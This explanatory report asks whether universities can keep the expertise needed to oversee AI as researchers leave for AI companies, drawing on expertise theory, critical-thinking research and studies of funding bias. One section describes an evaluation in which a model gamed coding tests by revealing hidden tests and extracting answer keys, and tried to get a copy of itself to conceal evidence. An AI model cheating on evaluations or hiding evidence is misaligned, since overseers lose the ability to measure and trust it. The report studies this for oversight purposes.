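# Whether universities can keep the expertise needed to govern advanced AI

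## The claim and its background

In September 2026 two American academics, the economist Bharat Chandar and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, warned that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern artificial intelligence (AI) because AI companies are drawing professors and students out of universities. Their article, *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier 2026), appeared in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security. The "labs" are frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general AI models. A net movement of researchers from universities to these companies is a brain drain if it is large enough to reduce what universities can do.

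Chandar studies how AI affects jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Bharat Chandar* page lists him as a research scholar and as research director for AI economics and policy. Lawfare's *Bharat Chandar* page lists him as a postdoctoral fellow, which is usually a fixed-term research job for someone who has recently finished a doctorate. He spent two years as an economist at Uber before his doctorate, so he has moved from a company to a university. Frazier directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, according to Texas Law's *Kevin Frazier* page, and is a senior editor at Lawfare. He regularly advises state and federal policymakers on how to speed up the adoption of new technology, according to Stanford Law School's *Kevin Frazier* biography. That makes it harder to attribute the warning to a general dislike of the industry, though both men work at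 universities and have an interest in how universities fare.

Chandar and Frazier begin from the old saying that knowledge is power. They write that millions of people use AI every day but far fewer see the state of the art, and that the power that comes with this expertise is concentrating in a "Silicon Tower", a play on academia's ivory tower. People inside it work with models months ahead of the public ones. OpenAI reports that its median researcher has AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour, though outsiders have no obvious way to check this figure. Chandar and Frazier expect whoever can use AI in this way to become more productive, more profitable and more powerful. They add that friends and colleagues have already left academic posts, including at Stanford and the University of Texas.

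### The argument in five premises

Governing AI includes writing laws, setting standards, deciding court cases and choosing what public bodies buy. It also includes oversight, which means checking what AI developers claim and do, and being able to act on the result. The subtitle of the Lawfare essay links the departure of professors and students directly to the loss of the expertise to govern. To test that link, a reader has to supply the steps in between. The steps below are a reconstruction, and their wording and numbering are not Chandar and Frazier's.

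1. Oversight of AI needs people who understand AI.
2. Some of those people must be independent of the companies they oversee.
3. Universities are where most such people train and work.
4. Universities are losing them to AI companies.
5. Nothing is making good the loss.

Conclusion: society may lose the ability to govern AI.

In this report, an independent researcher is someone whose pay, access, freedom to publish and next job do not depend on the company under study. Many university professors do not meet this definition, for instance because a company they study funds their laboratory.

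The premises need different kinds of evidence. Counting can mostly settle whether universities are losing researchers, while the need for independence depends on how incentives affect judgement and how far the public should trust a company's own experts. The fifth premise is easy to forget. Universities have always lost people to better-paid work, and the losses threaten oversight only if new graduates, government agencies and non-profit organisations fail to fill the gap. Someone who thinks they will fill it could accept every reported departure of 2026 and still reject the conclusion.

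### Doctorates, tenure and compute

A doctoral programme trains people to do research by having them do it. In the United States it commonly takes five years or more. The student takes advanced courses, then works on an original problem under a professor's supervision and writes up the results as a dissertation, which a committee of professors examines. In the sciences the student usually receives a stipend, often from the supervisor's grants. The supply of new experts therefore depends on having enough established experts willing to teach.

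Tenure is a permanent academic post that a university grants after a probationary period of several years and a review in which outside specialists judge the candidate's work. The university can then dismiss the professor only on narrow grounds, such as serious misconduct or a financial emergency. The usual justification is that tenure protects academic freedom, because a professor can publish a finding that annoys a donor, a minister or a large company without losing their job. However, tenure does not give the professor access to a company's systems. A tenured professor can take a leave of absence to work in industry for a fixed time and keep the university post, so a professor who takes a job at an AI company has not always resigned.

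In AI, "compute" means the computing power used to train, run and study models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. To train a large model, engineers run enormous quantities of text or images through it and gradually adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, to improve its predictions. A researcher with eight GPUs can study small models, or someone else's large model if its owner allows it, but building a competitive large model takes many thousands of GPUs.

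### How model-building moved to companies

Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, credit academic researchers with nearly all of the core technologies of AI, from the founding of Stanford's AI Lab in 1963 to the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012. Taxpayers funded much of this work. The Nation, in *How Silicon Valley Is Turning Scientists Into Exploited Gig Workers*, points to decades of research funding from the US Department of Defense and to the Canadian government's support for Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto.

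Hinton and his graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet in that laboratory using deep learning, a method that trains many-layered networks of simple computing units. In a 2012 international competition, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The South Korean daily Segye Ilbo, in *연봉 격차 넘어 GPU·데이터까지… 최전선 AI 연구도 기업 중심으로* ("Beyond the pay gap to GPUs and data"), recounts how the three men set up a company, DNNresearch, and sold it to Google. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for it, and the offers had reached $44 million when Hinton and his students stopped the auction and chose Google. Google completed the purchase in March 2013 and never disclosed the final price. DNNresearch had no products and no staff besides the three men, so Google had in effect bought a university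 research group.

After that sale, Krizhevsky and Sutskever went to Google, but Hinton kept his Toronto professorship and divided his time between the two, and Google gave his university research group $600,000 shortly before it announced the deal. Oxford reached a similar arrangement in 2014, when Google DeepMind hired all seven founders of two start-ups that had grown out of the university. Three of them were professors who kept joint posts, and Oxford received research funding worth millions of dollars. Fortune, in *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), describes part-time arrangements like these as the normal practice of the big corporate laboratories before ChatGPT, and a way for established academics to go on teaching doctoral students. Professors whom the magazine interviewed disagreed about whether the practice has since declined. Whether it has matters for the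 fourth premise, because a university loses much less when a professor spends two days a week at Google than when one leaves for good.

Rising computing costs then put universities further behind companies than hiring alone had. Klyman and colleagues estimate that Google spent under $1,000 in 2017 on its first transformer, the design behind today's language models. Computing for Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost almost $200 million. In 2024 Princeton announced plans to buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available, and in the same week Meta announced plans to buy 350,000. Academics with any access to such hardware typically had between one and eight GPUs. Public money has gone into closing the gap, but not on the same scale. The National Science Foundation is funding a $457 million facility at the University of Texas at Austin over ten years, which the consultancy BCG describes as the largest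 academic computing commitment in American history. That is a little over twice the cost of computing for Gemini Ultra alone.

Companies have overtaken universities in building notable machine-learning models. Klyman and colleagues report that universities produced more of these models each year than anyone else until 2014. In 2023 companies produced 51 and universities 15. Segye Ilbo, citing the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, puts companies' share of notable frontier models in 2025 at more than 90 percent. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) ("AI has sped up science and is hollowing out universities"), relays separate figures showing that academic laboratories built about 65 percent of large models on their own in the early 2010s and under 10 percent in the 2020s. These counts use different definitions of a model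 worth counting, so they can't be combined into a single trend, but they show changes of similar size in the same direction.

They leave open whether people who no longer build the leading models can still judge them. Michael Brenner, who holds appointments at Harvard and also works at Google, thinks they can. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *I don’t know if this is going to turn out well* (2026), he called it "simply impractical" for any university, even Harvard, to lead the building of large language models. He nonetheless considers universities more important than before, as "arbiters of truth". His example is a recent computer-assisted proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Brenner, who had worked on the problem as a graduate student, put everything else aside and spent about five days on the proof. By the end he was convinced that there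 had been progress, but not quite convinced that the proof was correct.

This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the 90 percent figure as proof of lost expertise. I think it applies only partly to oversight, because a mathematician can check a published proof at a desk, but an overseer who wants to know how an unreleased model behaves needs some form of access to the model.

### Earlier warnings, and what changed in 2026

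Scientists worried about losing independent experts in a new technology well before the rise of AI companies. In 2008 the biologist Paul Berg looked back on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where researchers had agreed on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. He urged scientists from publicly funded institutions to work out regulation with the wider public as early as possible, because he thought it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

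Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, quote Berg and apply his point to AI. The phrase "AI brain drain" was already in use by then. They cite an example from 2017, along with a 2019 study by Gofman and Jin of what happened to entrepreneurship in departments that lost AI professors. Jurowetzki and colleagues tracked researchers' careers through the affiliations on published papers and found a growing net flow from universities, especially elite ones, to technology companies. They also noted that companies had taken over the field's basic tools. The first software frameworks for deep learning, Theano and Caffe, came from universities, while the most popular ones by 2021, TensorFlow and PyTorch, came from Google and Facebook.

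Jurowetzki and colleagues opened their 2021 paper with a case that had alarmed many AI researchers. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job after a dispute with managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. Jurowetzki and colleagues used the case to illustrate the danger that companies would discourage research at odds with their commercial interests. They then argued, much as Chandar and Frazier do, that if high-impact public research on AI shrinks, public authorities are likely to lose attention and knowledge, and with them some of their capacity to regulate. They had data on the movement of researchers and on the citations those researchers received afterwards. They supported the claim about regulators with a plausible argument and some examples from work on algorithmic bias, but did not measure the effect.

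Other writers have since framed the worry more around science than government. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, published in March 2026, Schneier advised universities not to compete with technology companies on pay, because science does best as a broad ecosystem in which researchers at every level can thrive. The data have also improved, with the study *Attention and Money Is All You Need* drawing on payroll records.

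Technology companies had hired computer scientists and physicists for decades, but in 2026 they began recruiting from a wider range of disciplines. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reported for the Washington Post that AI companies were recruiting from departments of philosophy, economics and public policy to answer questions about the consequences of their growth. Since May, she wrote, Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors who work on AI and jobs. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, lists economists and philosophers who have moved to AI companies and compares these moves to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they police. The evidence for law is thinner. Hashim names no law professor, and the best sign that law schools are also losing faculty is that Frazier, who teaches at one, is among those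 warning about the problem.

By June 2026, Hashim's list of economists who had left their academic jobs for AI companies included Anton Korinek, who had recently appeared on a podcast with Chandar and Frazier. In November 2025, he joined Chandar, Frazier and their colleagues on *Scaling Laws*, which Frazier co-hosts, to discuss what AI would do to the economy. Korinek was then an economics professor at the University of Virginia and a new member of an advisory council at Anthropic.

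The departure of economists, lawyers and philosophers from universities affects oversight in a way that the loss of computer scientists does not. An agency writing a rule for AI needs someone who can explain how a model works, but it also needs people to estimate what the rule would cost, decide who should be liable when a system does harm, and judge which harms matter most. If only the computer scientists had left, a government could still have taken those questions to academics with no stake in the answers.

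A lack of compute explains these moves less well than it explains the engineers' moves, since philosophers rarely need much computing power. Hashim puts more weight on pay and access. Median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics run from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. A company job also lets scholars see decisions that outsiders cannot. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, did mention computing power to Business Insider, along with data and the prospect of lucrative share offerings. The News International relayed her remarks in *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Two of her professors will be away this year, including Chad Jones, whom Hashim counts among the economists who have left.

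## What a person must know and be able to judge to oversee AI

The first premise is that overseeing AI requires people who understand it. People can understand AI in different ways. An economist such as Chad Jones and an engineer who trains language models both understand AI, but neither could do the other's job.

People who build and train models know how data, compute and training methods shape a model's behaviour, and what tends to go wrong. People who measure models choose tasks, get the model to do its best at them and work out what the score means, which is closer to setting a fair exam than to programming. Lawyers, economists and philosophers study the consequences of use. Hardly anyone has all of this expertise, so an overseer relies on other people for part of it. The important question is how much of it the overseer must also have.

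### Doing the work and discussing it

Governments often have to decide technical matters before scientists agree about them. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) began to work out whose expertise should count in such decisions. They distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. A practitioner normally has both, while a very good science journalist may have only interactional expertise.

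The idea grew partly out of Collins's fieldwork. From the mid-1990s he spent years among the physicists of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves (ripples in space-time). *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) prints part of an argument he had in 2000 with the project's director, Barry Barish. The physicists had a 40-metre prototype and planned instruments four kilometres long. Barish argued that the prototype had already brought noise down to the level they needed, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had run with "power-recycling", a way of getting more light into the instrument. Barish said it had not, though the large instruments would need it. Collins then asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, but he thought that dealing with such noise would take hard work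 and that it was not a fundamental obstacle.

Collins could not have built either instrument, but he had found a gap between the evidence and the claim, drawing on the doubts of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist.

This is Collins's own account of his success, and the stronger evidence is limited. He later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a question-and-answer test, after nearly ten years of immersion in the field, but the test excluded mathematical questions and the organisers edited the answers to hide differences in style. Collins and Evans also conjecture that a person with only interactional expertise could in principle match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone, though they present this as a bold claim that may be wrong.

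Reading about a field gives a person weaker knowledge. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the pair's fuller classification, lists three levels of it. Beer-mat knowledge is knowing a bare fact, such as how a bishop moves, which isn't enough to make someone a chess player. Popular understanding goes deeper but works only for settled science. Primary-source knowledge comes from reading a field's own literature, but the reader may still not know which papers practitioners take seriously. Collins and Evans add that a clear explanation can make people feel they understand a science when they don't.

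Many oversight tasks resemble work that already relies on interactional expertise, such as peer review and the assessment of grant applications, which Collins and Evans say would be impossible without it. The table applies their distinction to AI. Its assignments are judgements about what each task involves, not claims made by Collins and Evans.

| Oversight task | Building and training models | Measuring models | Law, economics or ethics |
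|---|---|---|---|
| Question a developer about a safety claim | Interactional | Interactional | Little |
| Design and run a test of a model | Interactional | Contributory | Little |
| Find the cause of a behaviour inside a model | Contributory | Contributory | Little |
| Estimate what a rule would cost | Interactional | Interactional | Contributory |
| Decide whether a developer is liable for harm | Interactional | Interactional | Contributory |

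Only the search inside a model needs people who could build one. That weakens the first premise a little, because a country could oversee AI with far fewer model-builders than the companies employ, though it would still need some. Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise declines or becomes distorted unless the people who have it keep talking to practitioners, though they say the idea still needs testing. If they are right, an independent lawyer or economist can't keep up with AI by reading alone. Once nearly everyone who builds advanced models works for a company, the lawyer or economist has to rely on the companies for these conversations as well.

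People also cannot acquire interactional expertise just by claiming it. In their companion paper, *Expertise revisited II*, Collins and Evans reject the use of the term to let anyone who invokes it take part in technical decisions.

### What critical thinking is, and whether it transfers

A person may know a field well and still accept whatever a developer says about it. Most people would say that such a person lacks critical thinking, a term educators used loosely for decades. In 1987 a committee of the American Philosophical Association asked Peter Facione to examine the state of critical thinking and how to assess it. In *Critical Thinking*, Facione (1990) reports what 46 specialists, about half of them from philosophy departments, agreed on after six rounds of questions. He used the Delphi method, in which a director collects experts' written views, circulates them anonymously and invites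 everyone to reconsider.

The panel defined critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" that results in interpretation, analysis, evaluation and inference, together with an explanation of the evidence, concepts, methods, criteria and context behind the judgement. "Self-regulatory" means that thinkers also check their own reasoning for bias or self-interest. The panel was nearly unanimous that analysis, evaluation and inference are central to critical thinking. Almost two-thirds thought the term also covers attitudes such as fair-mindedness, while about a third wanted to confine it to skills. The majority view suits oversight better, because an analyst can have every skill and still be a poor overseer if they never think to use those skills on a friend's company.

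Critical-thinking capacity is the ability of a person or institution to test a claim without relying on the judgement of whoever made it. This definition is narrower than the panel's. An overseer with this capacity may use a developer's data but does not have to accept the developer's interpretation of them.

Can a university teach this ability by itself, or only as part of a subject? The philosopher John McPeck denied in 1981 that there was any general skill to teach. *Appendix Two*, an account of his position, quotes his main reason: "thinking is always thinking about X". Robert Ennis, the best-known defender of general critical-thinking abilities, disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* separates three versions of the claim that critical thinking belongs to particular subjects:

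- Every critical-thinking ability is specific to a subject as a matter of definition. This fails on simple counterexamples. Someone who can spot a confusion between necessary and sufficient conditions can spot it in any field.
- Standards of good thinking differ between fields. This is partly true, because nobody solves a differential equation in the way that an expert authenticates a Picasso. Ennis replied that some principles hold in many fields, such as testing a hypothesis by what it predicts.
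- People who think critically in one field often fail to do so in another. This is a claim about how people behave, so psychologists can test it.

The last version has the most evidence behind it. The psychologist Daniel Willingham, in *Critical Thinking*, argues that thinking depends on knowledge of the subject. His column, American Educator's *Ask the Cognitive Scientist* (2020), describes a well-known experiment in which researchers asked people how to destroy a tumour with a ray that also damaged healthy tissue. Some had just read an exactly analogous story about an attack on a fortress, and they still couldn't solve the problem. Nearly everyone solved it when the researchers mentioned that the story might help, so they had been able to use the idea but hadn't thought to.

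Willingham's other example bears more directly on testing AI. Science students learn that a control group should match the experimental group in everything except the treatment. But nobody can match two groups on every characteristic, and only someone who knows the research can say which ones matter. A person who compares two AI models faces the same difficulty. The comparison may be unfair if one model had more computing time, better tools or more attempts, and a tester who doesn't know that these things affect scores won't think to equalise them.

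According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides agree that critical thinking about any topic requires background knowledge of it, and Facione's panel took the same view. The remaining disagreement affects how much teaching a university loses when its AI professors leave. If Ennis is right, philosophers could still teach much of what overseers need in a general course. On McPeck's or Willingham's view, students learn to judge claims about AI from people who know AI, so the university would also lose some of its ability to teach judgement.

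Ennis favours teaching critical thinking both in a separate course and within other subjects. Davies calls the choice between the two a false alternative and supports infusion, one of the approaches Ennis set out in 1989. Bellevue College's *Critical Thinking* describes infusion as teachers of ordinary subjects also spelling out the principles of critical thinking. In immersion, students are expected to absorb those principles through the subject matter.

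Studies of teaching weakly favour combining separate instruction in critical thinking with subject teaching. Abrami, Bernard and colleagues pooled many experiments in *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations. Both generic and subject-specific skills improved, and dialogue, realistic problems and mentoring helped. Programmes that combined the two approaches did best, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that chance could explain the difference and that few of the studies followed students for long. In *Instructional effects on critical thinking* (2009), a small experiment with pairs of undergraduates, the groups taught by infusion and immersion did well on an open-ended problem. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016) also pooled earlier studies, and found that students improve substantially over a normal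 college education and that curriculum-wide efforts to teach critical thinking do not necessarily add lasting gains.

These results don't refute Willingham, who points out that evaluations tend to test students on the kind of task they practised, and that researchers who looked for transfer to new problems found little, and what they found soon faded. Overseers of AI constantly face new problems, so on this evidence it would be risky to rely on general courses to replace teachers who know the field. Controlled trials have begun to examine a further complication, the effect of AI tools on what students learn.

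### Five capacities, and what institutions add

The skills Facione's panel listed correspond fairly directly to things an overseer of AI must be able to do, although the panel did not have regulators in mind.

1. Say what would refute a developer's claim. "This model is safe to release" cannot fail until somebody names a result that would count against it. The panel's account of evaluating arguments includes working out how new data might confirm or undermine an opinion.
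2. Design a test that the developer did not choose. A model may score well because it is capable, or because the answers were in its training data. The panel's term for thinking of such rival explanations is "conjecturing alternatives". The overseer then needs a test that tells them apart.
3. Recompute a result from the raw data. The panel expects good thinkers to go back over their own methods and calculations for mistakes. An overseer has to do this with someone else's, and needs the record of each run as well as the published score.
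4. Declare the evidence insufficient. This takes a willingness to suspend judgement, which is harder than it sounds when a minister wants a yes or a no by Friday.
5. Ask questions that no company has a reason to ask. A developer has good commercial reasons to find out whether customers like its product. It has weaker reasons to find out whether the product lowers wages in another industry.

The first four are mostly matters of skill and knowledge. Asking unwelcome questions also depends on who pays the person asking.

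Skilled people still miss their own errors. People are typically unaware of their biases, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consciously trying to counteract them may even backfire. Procedures that keep a bias from operating work better. Journals use one when they don't tell referees who wrote a paper, and committees use one when members write down their opinions before the discussion starts. Facione likewise removed the experts' names so that nobody would defer to a famous colleague.

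Unlike an individual, an institution can have a second team repeat the work, which may reveal a mistake that the first team had no means of noticing. Peer review works only if the institution can find reviewers who know the field and don't answer to the author. Dissenters also need protection, because an expert who expects to lose a job for calling the evidence insufficient has a strong reason to accept it. Spero's doubts about LIGO reached its director through a visiting sociologist, and Timnit Gebru's case at Google shows why an expert might prefer to keep quiet.

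### Three answers from one set of runs

An evaluation from June 2026 required all five capacities. METR (2026), a non-profit group that tests AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses such tasks to estimate a "50% time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

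METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

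| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

An invented example shows why the rule for counting cheating matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three cheating attempts. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent (four out of seven) if the tester discards the cheating attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to half, so it is shorter than this length under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and longer under the other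 two.

METR's staff first had to decide which attempts were cheating, and that takes contributory expertise in software and measurement. They had to recognise the tricks and know that a model's cheating rate depends partly on how the tester words the instructions, so another team might have seen less cheating.

The choice of scoring rule depends on what the reader wants to know. An employer who wants to know whether the model can do a day's work as instructed will want cheating to count as failure. A security official may care more about what the model can achieve when it ignores instructions, and scoring cheating as zero hides some of that ability. But a model that finds the answer key to a long task hasn't shown that it could do the task, so 270 hours overstates its ability.

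Discarding the doubtful attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from 13 hours to almost six years of full-time work. Nobody could see this from the 71-hour figure alone. An overseer would have to ask which tasks had dropped out, much as Collins asked what the prototype had not yet tried.

METR could recompute the estimate because it had the record of every run. A reader who had only the 11.3-hour figure would have concluded, in line with Transformer's comparison, that the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, two models from Anthropic. METR then said that the evidence was insufficient and that none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

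METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold that OpenAI's own safety policy sets for a model's ability to improve AI. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores. The judgement may well be right, but OpenAI supplied those scores, and METR named no time horizon that would have changed its mind. To test the claim, a regulator would have to set that time horizon and a scoring rule before the next model arrived. It would also need new long tasks with the loopholes closed, and could vary the instructions to see how much the cheating changed.

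METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because that suggested OpenAI would also catch something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR wrote, it could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Companies have little commercial reason to press this concern, and a developer would naturally present the same drop as progress. OpenAI deserves some credit for telling METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

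The arrangement did little to protect dissent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could lawfully have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### A law professor, an engineer and a former employee

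A law professor who has never trained a model can still oversee AI. She needs contributory expertise in law, which she has, to decide whether a developer is liable, but interactional expertise is enough on the technical side. The LIGO conversation suggests a way to test whether she has it, which is to give her only METR's figure of 11.3 hours and see whether she thinks to ask how METR scored the attempts in which the model broke the rules. If she doesn't, she probably has primary-source knowledge at best, however many papers she has read. Years of work alongside engineers could get her further, if she had access to them.

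An engineer who cannot read a statute can rerun METR's analysis in an afternoon and build a better test in a month, but he can't tell whether the result matters in law. A statute may turn on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm or took reasonable care, and a test designed without that in mind may measure the wrong thing. His general intelligence won't make up for this. Willingham's column reports that experts think less well outside their specialism, even in a closely related one, and that neurologists, for example, do not diagnose heart cases well.

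Before two groups of experts can benefit from meeting, one has to learn the other's language. Collins and Evans give the example of British sheep farmers who knew things about their animals that government scientists needed after radioactive fallout reached the hills. The farmers had contributory expertise but no formal qualifications. To use that expertise, the scientists would have had to learn enough about sheep farming to understand what the farmers told them.

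Former employees of AI companies are harder to classify. They have contributory expertise and may know which published figures their old colleagues privately distrust. But critical-thinking capacity means testing a claim without relying on the judgement of whoever made it, and former employees may have helped to make the claims they are asked to test. Shares in the company or a confidentiality agreement would add to the difficulty. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly once they no longer see unreleased models. A sensible regulator would hire such people, ask them what to investigate, and have somebody else check what they say about their old employer.

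### Could checklists replace expert judgement?

If experts could write down the right steps once, a government would need far fewer experts. Inspectors with modest training would follow those steps, and it would matter much less where professors worked.

This argument is partly right. Experts who judge the same case often disagree for no good reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends splitting a judgement into separate tasks as one way to reduce the variation. A rule fixed in advance also stops evaluators from picking the figure that suits them after seeing the results. METR's practice of counting cheating as failure is such a rule, and applying it mechanically would have settled the figure at 11.3 hours.

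METR's staff distrusted that number without a rule telling them to. They noticed that the model had cheated so often that the usual method no longer measured what they wanted. Willingham's column describes how students who learn fixed steps struggle when a problem doesn't fit them. For example, a student who can work out how long two people need to paint a house together is often lost if the owner has already painted a quarter of it. Facione's panel similarly warned that good critical thinking is not rote or mechanical.

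Fixed procedures are less reliable for inspecting AI than for inspecting most other things. Unlike a bridge, an AI model can exploit loopholes in its inspection, and GPT-5.6 Sol found several. Developers may also train a model to pass a published checklist without making the model safer.

Checklists could still reduce the number of experts that oversight needs, especially for routine cases, although someone has to write them and notice when they stop working. Willingham's column also reports a way to make them less brittle, which is to also teach the purpose of each step. The psychologist Richard Catrambone found that students taught this way coped better with altered problems. An inspector who knows only the cheating rule will record a pass when faced with a trick that the rule doesn't mention, even if an audit law prescribes the steps in detail. Knowing that the rule exists so that the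 score reflects work done as instructed gives the inspector some chance of recognising the trick.

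## Independence from AI companies and access to their systems

The second premise is that some overseers must be independent of the companies they oversee, so that they are free to report any tricks they recognise. This independence can limit their access to evidence, because the companies decide who may examine their systems, and an expert can often get closer to the evidence only by accepting a company's terms.

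### Four conditions of independence

A researcher is independent of a company when the company controls none of the following:

- Pay, which includes grants, consulting fees, shares and free computing time as well as salary.
- Access to the data or models that the researcher needs. A company that can close an account after an unwelcome result has some control over the next one.
- Freedom to publish. Nobody at the company can block, delay or rewrite the findings.
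- The next job. The researcher isn't hoping for one at the company.

These conditions describe the company's power over researchers, and a researcher who fails one of them may still be honest. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) uses a definition under which a conflict of interest tends to make a person's judgement less reliable, whether or not the person acts on it. Readers who see only the finished paper usually can't tell whether the author acted on a conflict.

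Independence is different from competence. A retired judge with no ties to technology companies may be independent but unable to follow an evaluation report. METR's staff understood the GPT-5.6 Sol results better than almost anyone outside OpenAI, but OpenAI controlled their access and had to approve what they published.

Independence also doesn't require neutrality. A campaigner who wants to ban large models can still meet all four conditions, and people who disagree can check the work if the campaigner publishes their methods. Funding from a rival company is more awkward. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) report that Google questioned research by the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit critic, because Oracle had funded the group. They note that Google was adopting the view they hold themselves, that industry funding warps research.

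Professors on leave at AI companies, as some economists are in 2026, are harder to classify. They depend on the company for pay and access, and often for permission to publish, but their next job is more secure than most employees' because they can return to the university. When they return, the university pays their salary again, but they may still own shares in the company or be bound by a confidentiality agreement, so they may not regain their independence until much later.

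A university laboratory that runs on donated computing time may be independent of every company except the donor. Its independence from the donor depends largely on whether the gift is complete or must be renewed. For example, two of the four researchers who wrote *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) belong to a University of Washington centre that has received money and cloud-computing credits from Microsoft, one of the companies whose influence they studied. They disclosed this, and their findings were unfavourable to the industry. On a strict reading they still don't meet the pay condition, so it may be better to treat independence as a matter of degree.

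A doctoral student who hopes to work for the company under study may soften a sentence or choose a safer topic, even if the student takes no money from the company, needs no special access and has every right to publish. Disclosure rules will not reveal this because they cover past years, with a period of three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. The hope of a job could also make the student more critical, since companies sometimes hire people who have found flaws in their products.

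### Evidence that dependence matters

The relationship between industry funding and research results has been measured best in medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials declare who funded them, and that trials of similar treatments are often uniform enough to compare. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled the results of such comparisons. It included 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices.

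Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 industry studies would. Industry studies were also 1.34 times as likely to have favourable overall conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less often than those of other studies.

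Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between industry-sponsored and other studies on most standard checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments or whether they followed them up. Industry studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. A referee using a checklist of good practice could therefore have approved the industry studies without noticing any bias. A sponsor can affect the outcome before those checks apply, for instance by testing its drug against a weak competitor.

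Cochrane rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. For harms, the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the difference could be in either direction. Sponsors were not randomly assigned to trials, and companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs they expect to succeed, which would produce some of the gap without bias. Newer figures show a similar pattern in a narrower set of trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of those funded by industry alone and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding.

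Nobody has made an equivalent comparison for AI. Researchers have mostly counted ties to companies, without measuring how those ties affect results. Abdalla and Abdalla searched for grants or awards from 14 technology companies to 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 19 (58 percent) had received such money. When they also counted support from these companies during graduate study and any past employment there, including internships, the number rose to 32.

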